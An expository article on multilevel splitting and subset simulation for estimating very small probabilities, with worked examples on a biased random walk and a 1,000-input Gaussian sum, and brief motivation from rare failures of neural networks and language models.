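# Multilevel splitting and subset simulation for rare events, and their use on neural networks

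## Why small probabilities are hard to estimate, and how intermediate events help

Multilevel splitting is a family of simulation methods for estimating the probability of a rare event, meaning an outcome too improbable to measure by counting how often it occurs in ordinary random samples. It moves a population of samples through a series of intermediate events, each harder to reach than the one before, and multiplies the estimated probabilities of getting from one to the next. The idea comes from nuclear physics, where researchers used it to estimate how much radiation penetrates a shield. L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin (2006), in *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation*, trace it to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris and mention its later use in estimating the risk that two aircraft collide. In structural engineering, Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed a version called subset simulation for tall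 buildings and bridges at risk from earthquakes. Bréhier (2015), in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, lists RESTART and nested sampling as other variants. More recently, researchers have applied splitting to neural networks, where the rare event may be a misread image or a harmful sentence from a language model.

These applications mostly share one form. There is a random input x, from a distribution that a computer can sample. There is a score function g, which assigns each input a number saying how close it comes to the rare event, and the event happens when the score exceeds a threshold b. The task is to estimate

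p = P(g(x) > b).

*Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) gives an engineering example in which x holds the loads and material properties of a building, g(x) is the displacement of its roof, and b is the largest displacement the designers will tolerate. Engineers often use a counterpart of the score called a limit state function, and physicists use one called a reaction coordinate.

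The problem is hard because nobody has a formula for the set of inputs that fail. The only way to tell whether an input fails is to evaluate g, which can mean running a large neural network or a detailed mechanical model of a building. Checking a grid of inputs is infeasible when there are many variables. Problems with 1,000 input variables are not unusual in reliability engineering, and a grid with only two points per variable would then have about 10³⁰¹ points.

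Very small values of p still matter when a system gets many chances to fail. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that with a billion people running AI agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure can occur repeatedly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that a deployed model often receives orders of magnitude more queries than its evaluators sent before release. If p = 10⁻⁹, a billion independent uses have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure, while a test of a million uses will almost certainly produce none.

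### The error of direct sampling

The obvious method is to draw N independent inputs, count the K inputs whose score exceeds b, and estimate p by K/N. Each input contributes 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so a single contribution has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The average of N independent contributions has the same mean and variance p(1 − p)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative standard deviation, the standard deviation of the estimate as a fraction of the true value:

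√((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np) when p is small.

Np is the expected number of failures the simulation finds, and the precision of the estimate depends on that number. A relative standard deviation of 10% requires about 100 failures, which means a million evaluations for p = 10⁻⁴ and 10¹¹ for p = 10⁻⁹. Yang and colleagues give the latter figure for sampling a language model's outputs. At a thousand evaluations per second, 10¹¹ evaluations would take a little over three years. An advantage of direct sampling is that the formula does not depend on the number of input variables, and Zuev recommends using it to check more sophisticated methods wherever feasible.

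A sampling budget much smaller than 1/p usually produces no hits, so it doesn't give even a rough estimate of p. The chance that N samples contain no hit is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is 99.9% for p = 10⁻⁹ and a million samples. About one run in a thousand does contain a hit, nearly always just one, and gives an estimate of 10⁻⁶, which is a thousand times too high. A 95% chance of at least one hit requires roughly 3/p samples. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) puts this at about 3,000 samples for p = 10⁻³; for p = 10⁻⁹ it is three billion.

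The same thing happens at less extreme probabilities. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) describes 30 direct simulations, each with 16,000 samples, of a structure whose failure probability was about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. In 70% of the simulations, no failure occurred. The estimated probability and its estimated variance are then both zero, so the textbook error bar doesn't show that the estimate is unreliable. Rubino and Tuffin (2009) note in *An Introduction to Monte Carlo Methods and Rare Event Simulation* that the confidence interval in this case runs from 0 to 0.

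### Bias, variance and zero estimates

Direct sampling with a million samples at p = 10⁻⁹ has zero bias, where bias is the difference between an estimator's average over many runs and the true value. Almost all runs return 0 and a few return 10⁻⁶, and over many runs these average out to 10⁻⁹. The variance, which measures how far single runs scatter around that average, is very large relative to p, with a standard deviation of about 32 times p.

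A procedure that returns 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ every time has no variance and a bias of −50%, and for most purposes it would be far more useful than the unbiased procedure. Its mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias, is 0.25p², compared with about 1,000p² for the unbiased procedure. However, averaging 100 independent runs cuts the standard deviation by a factor of ten and leaves the bias unchanged.

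Estimates of exactly zero when p is positive need separate treatment. An unbiased method can produce them, as above, and repeated runs that all return zero look consistent. Mean squared error also penalizes them only lightly. Yang and colleagues observe that an underestimate adds at most 1 to the squared relative error, while an estimate 100 times too high adds 9,801. At p = 10⁻⁹, a procedure that always returned zero would therefore have a lower mean squared error than direct sampling with a million samples. Yang and colleagues instead count the orders of magnitude between the estimate and the true value, and assign a zero estimate an infinite error.

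Whether it is worse to underestimate or overestimate a small probability depends on how the estimate is used. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) argue that an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate causes false alarms and wasted auditing. They therefore propose an error measure with an adjustable balance between the two. The measure stays finite when the estimate is zero, so it can be used to compare methods whose estimates fall to zero with methods that systematically overestimate.

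### A product of larger probabilities

Zuev introduces intermediate events with a coin example. The probability of thirty heads in a row is about one in a billion, which is impractical to estimate by repeatedly flipping thirty coins until they all land heads. But this event is the last in a chain of nested events: heads on the first flip, heads on the first two, and so on. If the first k flips are heads, the probability that the next is also heads is 1/2, which is easy to measure. The probability of thirty heads is the product of thirty such factors.

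For a score function the nested events come from a rising series of thresholds, called levels, b₁ < b₂ < … < bₘ = b. An input whose score exceeds a high level also exceeds all the lower ones, so by the definition of conditional probability

p = P(g > b₁) × P(g > b₂ | g > b₁) × … × P(g > bₘ | g > bₘ₋₁).

This identity is exact for any choice of levels. The gain comes from choosing them so that no single factor is small.

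Suppose p = 10⁻⁹, the levels split it into nine factors of 0.1, and each factor is estimated from its own 1,000 independent samples from the right conditional distribution. By the formula for direct sampling, the squared relative standard deviation of each estimate is 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. When independent estimates are multiplied, their squared relative standard deviations nearly add, so the total is about 9 × 0.009 = 0.081, which is a relative standard deviation of about 28%. (The exact squared value is 1.009⁹ − 1, which gives 29%.) This takes 9,000 samples, while direct sampling would need about 12 billion for the same accuracy.

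The advantage over direct sampling grows as the event gets rarer. If each level has a conditional probability of 0.1, an event of probability 10⁻ᵐ needs m levels, and the squared relative error is about 9m/n with n samples per level. Keeping the relative error at 10% therefore takes about 900m² samples in total, or about 73,000 for p = 10⁻⁹. Going from p = 10⁻⁹ to p = 10⁻¹⁸ requires four times as many samples with this method and a billion times as many with direct sampling. *Safe Start* (2026) describes the general aim of such methods as a sample size that depends on p only through its logarithm.

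Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) point out in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* that, for a given number of levels, the variance is smallest when all the factors are equal. More levels reduce the variance further, but each requires another batch of samples. A rough analysis by L’Ecuyer and colleagues that accounts for this extra sampling gives a best factor of e⁻², or about 0.135. Zuev reports 0.1 as nearly optimal for subset simulation. Efficiency seems to change little near the optimum, and the exact factor seldom determines whether a run succeeds.

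This example assumes that we can draw independent samples from each conditional distribution. The product of the estimated factors is then unbiased, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. In practice, we have no practical way to draw such samples directly. Drawing inputs at random and keeping those above the eighth level would take 100 million draws per kept sample, which is the original problem of needing too many draws. Splitting methods instead have to generate the conditional samples from the few already available.

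### The splitting loop

They do it with a population of n samples, called particles. Details differ from field to field, but the loop is much the same everywhere:

1. Draw n particles from the original distribution and compute the score of each.
2. Set the next level, either at a value chosen in advance or from the scores themselves, for example at the score that the best tenth of the particles exceed.
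3. Record the fraction of particles above the level, and discard the rest.
4. Copy randomly chosen survivors until there are n particles again.
5. Move the copies, so that they become different samples from the same conditional distribution, and compute their new scores.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches b, then multiply all the recorded fractions.

If no particle gets past some level, the recorded fraction is 0 and so is the product. Splitting can therefore also produce an estimate of zero, but this is much less likely than in direct sampling because each step involves an event of moderate probability. Setting the levels from the particles' scores avoids this problem as long as the scores keep rising.

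Most of the difficulty is in step 5. Ten identical copies of a particle contain no more information than one, so the algorithm has to make them differ. When the system evolves in time, as a random walk does, each copy can continue from the point where its parent crossed the level, with fresh random numbers. A static input does not evolve, so the usual tool is a Markov chain move, a random change that the algorithm accepts or rejects by a rule that preserves the conditional distribution above the current level. In the simplest version, the algorithm proposes a nearby input x′ by a procedure equally likely to propose the reverse change. If x′ is at least as probable as x under the original distribution, it passes the first test. Otherwise, it passes with probability equal to the probability of x′ divided by that of x. If x′ passes, the algorithm computes g(x′) and keeps x′ only if this score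 is above the level. If x′ fails either test, the particle stays at x.

If the population starts with the right conditional distribution, the rule makes moves between any two inputs equally frequent in both directions, so the population keeps that distribution. The particles are still not independent, because a copy that has moved once usually resembles its parent. Small moves are mostly accepted but change the particle slowly, while large moves are mostly rejected because they fall below the level. Making more moves helps but requires more evaluations of g. Bréhier and colleagues note that, compared with the ideal algorithm, moves of this kind introduce bias and correlation between particles, and that both vanish as the number of moves per step goes to infinity. The 28% in the worked example is therefore a target, and estimates from actual runs with the same 1,000 particles per level will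 generally scatter more widely.

The loop also needs a score that rises as the system approaches the event, such as a building's roof displacement. An event such as "the agent deleted important data" may have only a yes-or-no outcome, which leaves nothing to set intermediate levels on. The perfect score would be the probability of eventually reaching the event from the current state, but Yang and colleagues show that computing it exactly is infeasible for a language model. It requires summing over all continuations, and the small model GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ continuations of just ten tokens (the word fragments that such a model writes one at a time). Before the first token, the perfect score is also the same as p, the probability to be estimated.

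### Importance sampling

The main alternative to splitting is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a proposal distribution q that favours the rare event and multiplies each hit by the weight π(x)/q(x), where π is the original distribution. The average of the weighted hits is an unbiased estimate of p provided that q can produce every failing input that π can. The ideal proposal, π restricted to the rare event, would give the exact answer from a single sample, but computing its weights requires knowing p. Approximations to it can be extremely efficient; *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026), for example, builds them from mathematical approximations that become accurate as the event gets rarer. However, a proposal that neglects part of the event can give misleading estimates. Suppose a failure with p = 10⁻⁹ can happen in two equally likely ways, and q raises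 the probability of the first to one half but leaves the second at 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Nearly every run of 1,000 samples will then return about half the true value, with a misleadingly small spread. The estimator is still unbiased because about one run in two million will include a failure of the second kind, with a weight of 1, and return a million times the true value.

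## A random walk that must climb twenty steps: splitting with fixed levels

The oldest form of splitting fixes both the levels and the number of copies before the run begins. In Kahn and Harris's 1951 version, whenever a particle of radiation enters a more important region, the simulation replaces it with two particles, gives each half the weight, and follows them independently. Kahn and Mann (1957), in *Monte Carlo*, credit the idea and the name to John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, also trace the method to Rosenbluth and Rosenbluth's 1950s work on the shapes of polymer molecules. In the 1990s the method returned as RESTART in work on computer and telecommunication networks, such as Villen-Altamirano and Villen-Altamirano (1994), in *Restart*. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1999), in *Multilevel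 Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities*, gave a precise answer to how many copies to make.

A random walk is a good first example because its exact answer can be used to check the estimate. The walk starts at position 1. At each step it goes up by one with probability 1/3 or down by one with probability 2/3, and it stops when it reaches 20 or 0. The rare event is reaching 20 before 0. The position can represent the length of a queue whose server works twice as fast as customers arrive, and the rare event is then the queue growing to 20 before it empties.

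Let h(i) be the chance of success from position i. After one step the walk is at i + 1 or i − 1, so h(i) = ⅓h(i + 1) + ⅔h(i − 1). Rearranging gives

h(i + 1) − h(i) = 2[h(i) − h(i − 1)],

which means that each position adds twice as much to the chance of success as the one below it. Since h(0) = 0 and h(20) = 1, the solution is

h(i) = (2ⁱ − 1)/(2²⁰ − 1).

From position 1 the chance is 1/1,048,575, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. A thousand direct simulations would return zero 99.9% of the time.

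The score is the walk's position, and the levels are 2, 3, ..., 20. Replacing 20 by i + 1 in the formula gives the chance that a walk at i reaches the next level before it falls to 0, which is (2ⁱ − 1)/(2ⁱ⁺¹ − 1). This chance is 1/3 from position 1, 3/7 from position 2 and 7/15 from position 3, and it quickly approaches 1/2. The product of all nineteen factors is again 1/(2²⁰ − 1), because each numerator after the first cancels the previous denominator.

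Splitting with a fixed factor R then works as follows:

1. Start 1,000 walks at position 1.
2. Run each walk until it either reaches a new level or falls to 0, and discard it if it falls to 0.
3. When a walk reaches any of the levels 2 to 19 for the first time, replace it with R copies, which continue from that position with separate random numbers.
4. Count the arrivals at 20, and divide the count by 1,000 × R¹⁸.

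A copy inherits its parent's history, so it does not split again at a level its parent had already reached. The exponent is 18 because a walk that reaches 20 has passed through eighteen splits.

### Why any factor gives an unbiased estimate

Each start can be treated as a bundle of R¹⁸ walks that make identical moves until they reach level 2. There the bundle separates into R smaller bundles, which move independently until they reach level 3 and separate again. Any one walk in the bundle goes up with probability 1/3 and down with probability 2/3 at every step, so its chance of reaching 20 is exactly p. The walks in a bundle are far from independent, but the expected number of successes is still the sum of their individual chances. Each start therefore produces R¹⁸p arrivals on average, and dividing the total count by 1,000 × R¹⁸ gives an estimate whose average is p.

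This argument holds even if R is poorly suited to the problem. Glasserman and colleagues show that it also holds when the number of copies is random, provided that the number is chosen independently of everything else in the simulation and the final division uses the mean number of copies in place of R. For a factor of 1.5, for example, we make two copies with probability 1/2 and otherwise let the single walk continue.

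### Choosing the number of copies

The factor has a very large effect on everything except the bias. These are the exact results for 1,000 starts, rounded:

| Average copies per split | Expected arrivals at 20 | Runs that return zero | Relative standard deviation | Expected steps per run | Steps for a 10% relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct sampling) | 0.001 | 99.9% | 3,200% | 3,000 | 315 million |
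| 1.5 | 1.4 | 44% | 128% | 10,700 | 1.8 million |
| 2 | 250 | almost none | 19% | 131,000 | 500,000 |
| 3 | 370,000 | almost none | 8% | 53 million | 32 million |

With a factor of 2, each walk that reaches a level becomes two, and on average about one of the two reaches the next level, so the number of walks stays roughly constant. Glasserman and colleagues prove that keeping this balance is the best choice as the event becomes rarer. If the chance of reaching the next level is the same at every level, the factor should be one divided by that chance. They compare methods by multiplying the variance by the expected amount of computation, because comparing variance alone would always favor more copies.

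With a factor of 3, each arrival leads to about 1.5 arrivals at the next level, so the population grows exponentially. The extra computation adds little accuracy. The relative standard deviation is 8%, because the 370,000 arrivals descend from only about 220 of the original 1,000 walks. If the arrivals were independent, it would be about 0.16%. Using a factor of 2 and starting about 6,300 walks would give the same accuracy with roughly one sixty-fourth of the steps.

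With a splitting factor of 1.5, each arrival at one level leads to about 0.75 arrivals at the next, so the population tends to die out. In 44% of runs it dies out before level 20, and the estimate is zero. If arrivals were independent, an expected count of 1.4 would give zero in only 24% of runs, but walks that share an ancestor tend to succeed or fail together. The other runs overestimate p by a factor of 1.8 on average, which makes the overall average correct. Three repeated runs would all give zero about 9% of the time.

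The variance formula shows where the error comes from in each case. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1996), in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation: Analysis of Simple Cases*, derive it as a sum with one term for each level. After division by p², each term is the chance of failing to reach the next level, divided by the expected number of arrivals there. For this walk, with n starts and a whole-number factor R, the squared relative standard deviation reduces to

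(2/n) × [1 + 2/R + (2/R)² + … + (2/R)¹⁸].

When R = 2, all nineteen terms are equal and the total is 38/n. When R is smaller, the terms for the highest levels dominate because few walks get that far. A larger R shrinks the later terms but not the first, which is 2/n, so reducing the total below 2/n requires more starts, however many copies are made.

Errors in the splitting factor also compound with height. If the walk must reach 40 instead of 20, with a split at every level in between, a factor of 2 still gives about 250 expected arrivals from 1,000 starts. A factor of 1.5 gives 0.0045 expected arrivals, so more than 99.5% of runs return zero. A factor of 3 gives over a billion.

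Glasserman and colleagues found the same pattern in a less artificial system, a server that handles a queue of arriving jobs but gives priority to another job that keeps returning. They estimated the probability that the queue reaches 40 before the system empties, which was 5.68 × 10⁻¹³ in one configuration, and ran each factor for about 500 seconds. The best factor by their theory was about 4.1. A factor of 4 gave a relative error of 5%, while factors of 3 and 5 gave 16% and 10%. A factor of 2 gave an estimate of exactly zero. A factor of 7 gave a relative error of 131% and an estimate nearly three times too high, because the computing time went to the descendants of a few starts.

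The factor can therefore be somewhat wrong without ruining the estimate, but rarer events leave less room for error. In another configuration of the same system, choosing the factor from a per-step success probability that was 10% too low doubled the relative error, from 6% to 12%, for an event of probability 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. For an event of probability 5 × 10⁻³⁰, the error rose from 12% to 107%. Rounding can do similar damage. With forty levels and an ideal factor of 2.33, rounding the factor to 2 reduced the expected number of arrivals at the top to 0.001 per start. Choosing randomly between two and three copies raised this to 0.44.

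### Fixing the number of walks instead

The right splitting factor depends on the chances of passing the levels, which the simulation is supposed to estimate. Fixed-effort splitting avoids this problem by starting the same number of walks at every level and multiplying the fractions that reach the next one, as in the general splitting loop. The fewer walks that reach a level, the more copies each one receives.

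This estimate is also unbiased. As long as at least one walk arrives at a level, the expected fraction that reaches the next level is the true conditional probability, whatever the earlier fractions were. If none arrives, the estimate is zero. L'Ecuyer and colleagues prove the general case by induction on the number of levels.

For the twenty-step walk, fixed effort with 1,000 walks per level has a relative standard deviation of about 14% and takes about 259,000 steps. Reducing that deviation to 10% would take about 530,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for fixed splitting with a factor of 2. Fixed effort is therefore almost as efficient, and it doesn't require knowing the factor in advance. A zero estimate is practically impossible, because all 1,000 walks at some level would have to fail when each has at least a one-in-three chance of succeeding.

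In theory, fixed splitting with the ideal factor is slightly better than fixed effort as p goes to zero. It also needs less memory, because the computer can follow one walk and its descendants to the end before starting the next. With fixed effort, the computer has to store every arrival at a level before it can work out how many copies to make. L'Ecuyer and colleagues still conclude that fixed effort is usually preferable in real applications, because fixed splitting is so sensitive to its factors. This seems right when the conditional probabilities are not already roughly known. Fixed effort still needs sensible levels, which is one reason to choose them during the run.

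### Walks that fall back

Much of the computation in this example goes into walks that fail. A walk at 19 has about an even chance of reaching 20, but if it misses, it has to fall to 0 before the simulation counts it as a failure. A simple remedy is to abandon a walk once it falls a set distance below its starting level. This biases the estimate, because a few of the abandoned walks would have recovered. Glasserman and colleagues (1996) calculate the bias for this walk. Abandoning walks after a fall of five levels makes the expected estimate 19% too low, while waiting for a fall of ten makes it only 0.4% too low.

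RESTART saves the work without the bias. It splits a walk every time the walk crosses a level upward, including levels it has crossed before, and marks one of the copies as the original. The other copies stop as soon as they fall back through the level at which they were created. The original continues, and if it climbs back it splits again, which makes up for the copies that stopped. No more walks go down to 0 than the simulation started with. However, the number of walks varies more from run to run, and repeated splits produce related walks that share more of their history. L'Ecuyer and colleagues report that neither RESTART nor ordinary splitting is better in every case. RESTART is still used, for instance to check probabilistic computer models, as Budde and Hartmanns describe in *Replicating Restart with Prolonged Retrials*.

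Russian roulette is an alternative that goes back to the early work on particles. The simulation stops an unpromising walk with probability, say, 1/2 and doubles its weight if it survives, so the walk's expected contribution stays the same. In an experiment with two queues, L'Ecuyer and colleagues found that unbiased methods of this general kind improved efficiency by a factor of about three.

### The best score and why it is unknown

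The walk is an unusually easy case because every walk that reaches a level is in the same position and has the same chance of going further. Most systems need more than one number to describe their state. In a network of two queues, where customers pass from the first to the second, the chance that the second queue overflows depends on both lengths. If the score is the length of the second queue alone, two simulations can reach the same level with very different chances of going further. The 1996 analysis shows that these differences add a term to the variance of the estimate, and that this term grows with the variance of the chances. A bad enough score can make splitting less accurate than direct sampling, or lead it away from the region where most failures occur.

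The perfect score, the chance of eventually reaching the event from the current state, removes these differences. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2016) calls it the committor function. For the walk this is h(i), which is about 0.001 at position 10 and 0.5 at position 19. Because h(i) rises with i, using the position as the score produces the same levels as using h(i). In higher dimensions there is usually no such substitute, and computing the perfect score would mean solving the original problem from every state.

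There are several ways to approximate it. L'Ecuyer and colleagues describe a method by Booth and Hendricks that divides the states into regions, records what fraction of the simulations entering each region go on to reach the event, and uses these fractions as the score in later runs. This works only if some of the early simulations reach the event. Another approach uses large deviations theory, which studies the most likely way for a very unlikely event to happen. In *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting*, Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues show that the levels should be consistent with this path, but that levels chosen this way often fail to give the best possible efficiency.

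The definition of the event sometimes shows what a score leaves out. Bréhier and Lelièvre (2018), in *On a New Class of Score Functions to Estimate Tail Probabilities*, consider a process that must be above a threshold at a fixed final time. If the score is just the current value, a particle can pass the highest level early and fall back below the threshold before the end. If every particle does this, the estimate is zero. Bréhier and Lelièvre therefore use scores that depend on the time as well as the current value, and that count a particle as having reached the top level only if it is above the threshold at the final time.

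## A Gaussian problem with a thousand inputs: subset simulation

Subset simulation applies splitting to static inputs, which the computer draws all at once before calculating a score. Au and Beck tested it in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001) on an oscillator driven by random noise and a five-story building in an earthquake. Even an earthquake fits this form if we treat its series of random shocks as one long list of inputs.

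Zuev applies the method to a simpler problem with a known answer. The input is 1,000 independent standard normal numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is their sum, and the rare event is a sum above 200. Since variances of independent numbers add, the sum is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √1,000, or about 31.6. The threshold is therefore 6.32 standard deviations above the mean, and the exact probability is 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁰.

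### The algorithm

Before the run, the user chooses the number of samples N in each population and the fraction p₀ that will pass each level, usually 0.1. The splitting loop then takes this form:

1. Draw N independent inputs and compute their scores.
2. Sort the scores and set the first level halfway between the lowest score in the top 10% and the next score down. The estimated probability of passing this level is then exactly p₀.
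3. Use the p₀N inputs above the level as seeds. Starting from each seed, run a Markov chain of 1/p₀ states, counting the seed itself, with moves that preserve the conditional distribution above the level. This gives N inputs again.
4. Sort the new scores, set the next level in the same way, and repeat.
5. Stop when at least p₀N members of the current population exceed the final threshold b. If n of them do, and this is the m-th population, the estimate of p is p₀ᵐ⁻¹ × n/N.

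Users normally discard the first moves of a Markov chain, because the chain needs them to forget an arbitrary starting point. Here the seeds already follow the right distribution, except for a small effect from choosing the level using the same samples. Papaioannou, Betz and colleagues (2015), in *MCMC algorithms for Subset Simulation*, note that the estimate has a bias of order 1/N, which is negligible compared with its random spread.

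*Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (Zuev, Beck and colleagues, 2011) explains why the exact value of p₀ matters little. For a fixed total number of samples, the squared relative standard deviation of the estimate is proportional to (1 − p₀)/(p₀(ln p₀)²), if the correlation between samples does not depend on p₀. The best value is about 0.2. Choosing 0.1 instead increases the relative standard deviation by only 5%, and choosing 0.3 increases it by only 2%.

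### One run and a hundred runs

Zuev used N = 3,000 and p₀ = 0.1, so each population had 300 seeds and each seed produced nine new states. If each level had a conditional probability of exactly 0.1, the thresholds on the sum would be 40.5 at the first level, 73.6 at the second and 189.7 at the ninth. The steps between levels get shorter because the tail of the normal distribution falls off faster further out.

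In the run that Zuev describes in detail, no sum exceeded 200 in the initial population or in the first five conditional ones. The next four populations contained 3, 6, 59 and 582 such sums. Since 582 is more than 10% of 3,000, the algorithm stopped there, and the estimate was

10⁻⁹ × 582/3,000 = 1.94 × 10⁻¹⁰,

which is 53% too high. The run took 3,000 + 9 × 2,700 = 27,300 evaluations of the score. Direct sampling with the same budget would find a failure in about one run out of 290,000.

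Over 100 independent runs, the average estimate was 1.18 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the standard deviation was 74% of that average. The standard error of the average is therefore about 7%, so its distance from the true value is not evidence of bias. A single run's result is best read as an order of magnitude. If the logarithm of the estimate is roughly normal, as we expect for a product of many factors, about 70% of runs fall within a factor of two of the median.

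Direct sampling would need about 14 billion evaluations to match this spread, roughly 500,000 times as many as subset simulation. To reduce the spread to 10%, direct sampling would need about 790 billion evaluations. Subset simulation would need about 1.5 million, assuming its spread shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

These are large savings, but the run was much less accurate than the product formula suggests. If the samples at every level were independent, 3,000 per population would give a relative standard deviation of 17%. The rest of the error comes from the Markov chains, and with 1,000 inputs it is hard to make them move well.

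### Where the samples are

The density of a standard normal vector is highest at the origin, but samples with many inputs are practically never close to it. With 1,000 inputs, the squared length of the vector is a sum of 1,000 squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean 1,000 and standard deviation √2,000, or about 45. The length itself is about √1,000 ≈ 31.6, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Nearly all the samples lie in a thin shell around that radius, because the shell's much larger volume outweighs its lower density.

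The simplest Markov chain move, the Metropolis algorithm, fails here because its first test compares the densities of whole vectors. Suppose the proposal adds an independent standard normal number to each input. In 1,000 dimensions the added vector is nearly perpendicular to the current one, so their squared lengths add, and the sum is about 2,000 instead of about 1,000. The density is proportional to e^(−|x|²/2), so it is typically lower at the proposed point by a factor of about e⁵⁰⁰, or 10²¹⁷, and the algorithm almost never accepts the move.

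Smaller steps solve the acceptance problem but barely move the particle. For a standard normal target with 1,000 inputs, the best step has a standard deviation of about 0.076 per input, and the algorithm then accepts about 23% of proposals. Such a step typically changes the sum of the inputs by 2.4, while the sum's natural standard deviation is 31.6. Papaioannou and colleagues cite a result by Gelman, Roberts and Gilks that the algorithm's efficiency is about 0.331/d for d inputs, so it needs about 3,000 moves to produce the equivalent of one independent sample, whereas each seed in Zuev's example makes nine moves.

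### Testing each input separately

Au and Beck's solution is to apply the density test to each input on its own. The move from a current vector x has three parts:

1. For each input xₖ, propose a nearby value, for example by adding a normal random number.
2. Accept the new value with probability min(1, φ(new)/φ(old)), where φ is the standard normal density. Otherwise keep the old value of that input.
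3. Compute the score of the resulting vector. If it is above the current level, move there; if it is not, stay at x.

With steps of standard deviation 1, each proposal changes about 70% of the inputs, and the chance that all 1,000 density tests fail is negligible. The tests keep each input's distribution standard normal, so the vector also stays in the shell.

To see why the move preserves the right distribution, consider one input and two possible values, a and c. The rate of moves from a to c is the density at a, times the chance of proposing c, times the chance of accepting it:

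φ(a) × q(c|a) × min(1, φ(c)/φ(a)) = q(c|a) × min(φ(a), φ(c)).

If the proposal is symmetric, so that q(c|a) = q(a|c), the rate in the other direction is the same. This property is called detailed balance. For independent inputs, the density of the whole vector is the product of the individual densities, so multiplying the 1,000 equations together gives detailed balance for the vector. Detailed balance still holds after the check against the level. The algorithm rejects every move to a vector below the level, and among vectors above it, the conditional density is the original density divided by a constant, which cancels from both sides.

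The multiplication step requires the inputs to be independent. If two inputs are correlated, the relative probability of two values of one input depends on the other, so testing each input separately preserves the wrong distribution. The inputs need not be normal or have the same distribution, as long as each has a known density. Engineers usually handle dependent inputs by generating them from independent normal variables through a transformation and running the Markov chain on those variables.

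Small departures from detailed balance can bias the estimates. In 2011, Santoso and colleagues proposed a variant that kept the ordinary whole-vector proposal but redrew candidates until one passed the density test. This avoids wasted moves but satisfies detailed balance only approximately. When Papaioannou and colleagues ran it 500 times on a linear problem, the estimates were biased, and the bias tended to grow with more inputs and rarer failures. The other algorithms in the comparison, which satisfy detailed balance exactly, were essentially unbiased.

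### A proposal that preserves the Gaussian exactly

For normal inputs there is a simpler move that doesn't need a density test at all. Papaioannou and colleagues introduced it into subset simulation, noting that Radford Neal had used the same proposal in 1998 for another class of Gaussian models. From the current vector u, it proposes

u′ = ρu + √(1 − ρ²) ξ,

where ξ is a fresh vector of independent standard normal numbers and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. Each component of u′ is normal with mean 0 and variance ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1, so a standard normal vector remains one. The pair (u, u′) also has the same joint distribution if we swap the two vectors, which gives detailed balance. The only remaining test is whether the score of u′ is above the level.

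Shrinking the old vector before adding noise keeps the squared length of u′ at about ρ² × 1,000 + (1 − ρ²) × 1,000 = 1,000 for any ρ. An ordinary Metropolis proposal adds noise without shrinking the old vector, so the new vector is too long and leaves the shell.

Au and Patelli, in *Rare Event Simulation in Finite-Infinite Dimensional Space*, reached the same move by another route. They wrote each normal input as a scaled sum of many hidden normal variables and applied the component-wise algorithm to the hidden variables. As the number of hidden variables goes to infinity, the proposal for the original input becomes exactly the one above. Its coefficient is ρ = 1 − 2κ, where

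κ = ∫₀^∞ w² Φ(−w/2) q(w) dw,

q is the density of the proposed step, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For normal steps of standard deviation 1, κ is 0.113 and ρ is 0.77.

This result also applies to Zuev's example, because the sum of the 1,000 inputs, divided by √1,000, is a scaled sum of many normal variables. Component-wise moves with steps of 1 therefore change it in almost the same way as the Gaussian-preserving proposal with ρ = 0.77. Papaioannou and colleagues found that component-wise moves with steps of 1 and the Gaussian-preserving proposal with ρ = 0.8 performed about equally well in high dimensions. The main practical advantage of the Gaussian-preserving proposal is that the user sets ρ directly. Au and Patelli found that component-wise moves with normal or uniform steps cannot bring ρ below about 0.6, however large the steps are.

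### Why the moves fail more often at higher levels

Both moves pull the sum back toward zero, which causes more rejections as the level rises. At the sixth level, the sum must exceed about 150. If a particle has a sum of 155, a proposal with ρ = 0.77 gives a sum with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 20, so its chance of staying above the level is about 7%. With ρ = 0.94, the mean is 146, the standard deviation is 11, and the chance is about one in three. A larger ρ makes moves smaller but more likely to be accepted.

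Zuev and colleagues measured this trade-off for a linear score with 1,000 inputs and component-wise moves. The step size in the table is the standard deviation of the proposed change to each input, and the best step is the one that gives the least correlation between successive states:

| Level | Sum must exceed | Moves accepted with step 1 | Best step | Moves accepted with best step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
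| 1 | 40.5 | 53% | 1.1 | 52% |
| 2 | 73.6 | 35% | 0.8 | 41% |
| 3 | 97.7 | 23% | 0.6 | 40% |
| 4 | 117.6 | 16% | 0.4 | 49% |
| 5 | 134.9 | 11% | 0.4 | 43% |
| 6 | 150.3 | 8% | 0.4 | 37% |

Zuev's example used a step size of 1 throughout. By the ninth level, the normal approximation with ρ = 0.77 gives an acceptance rate of about 3%. At least three quarters of the chains then never leave their seeds, so most of the new population consists of seeds repeated ten times.

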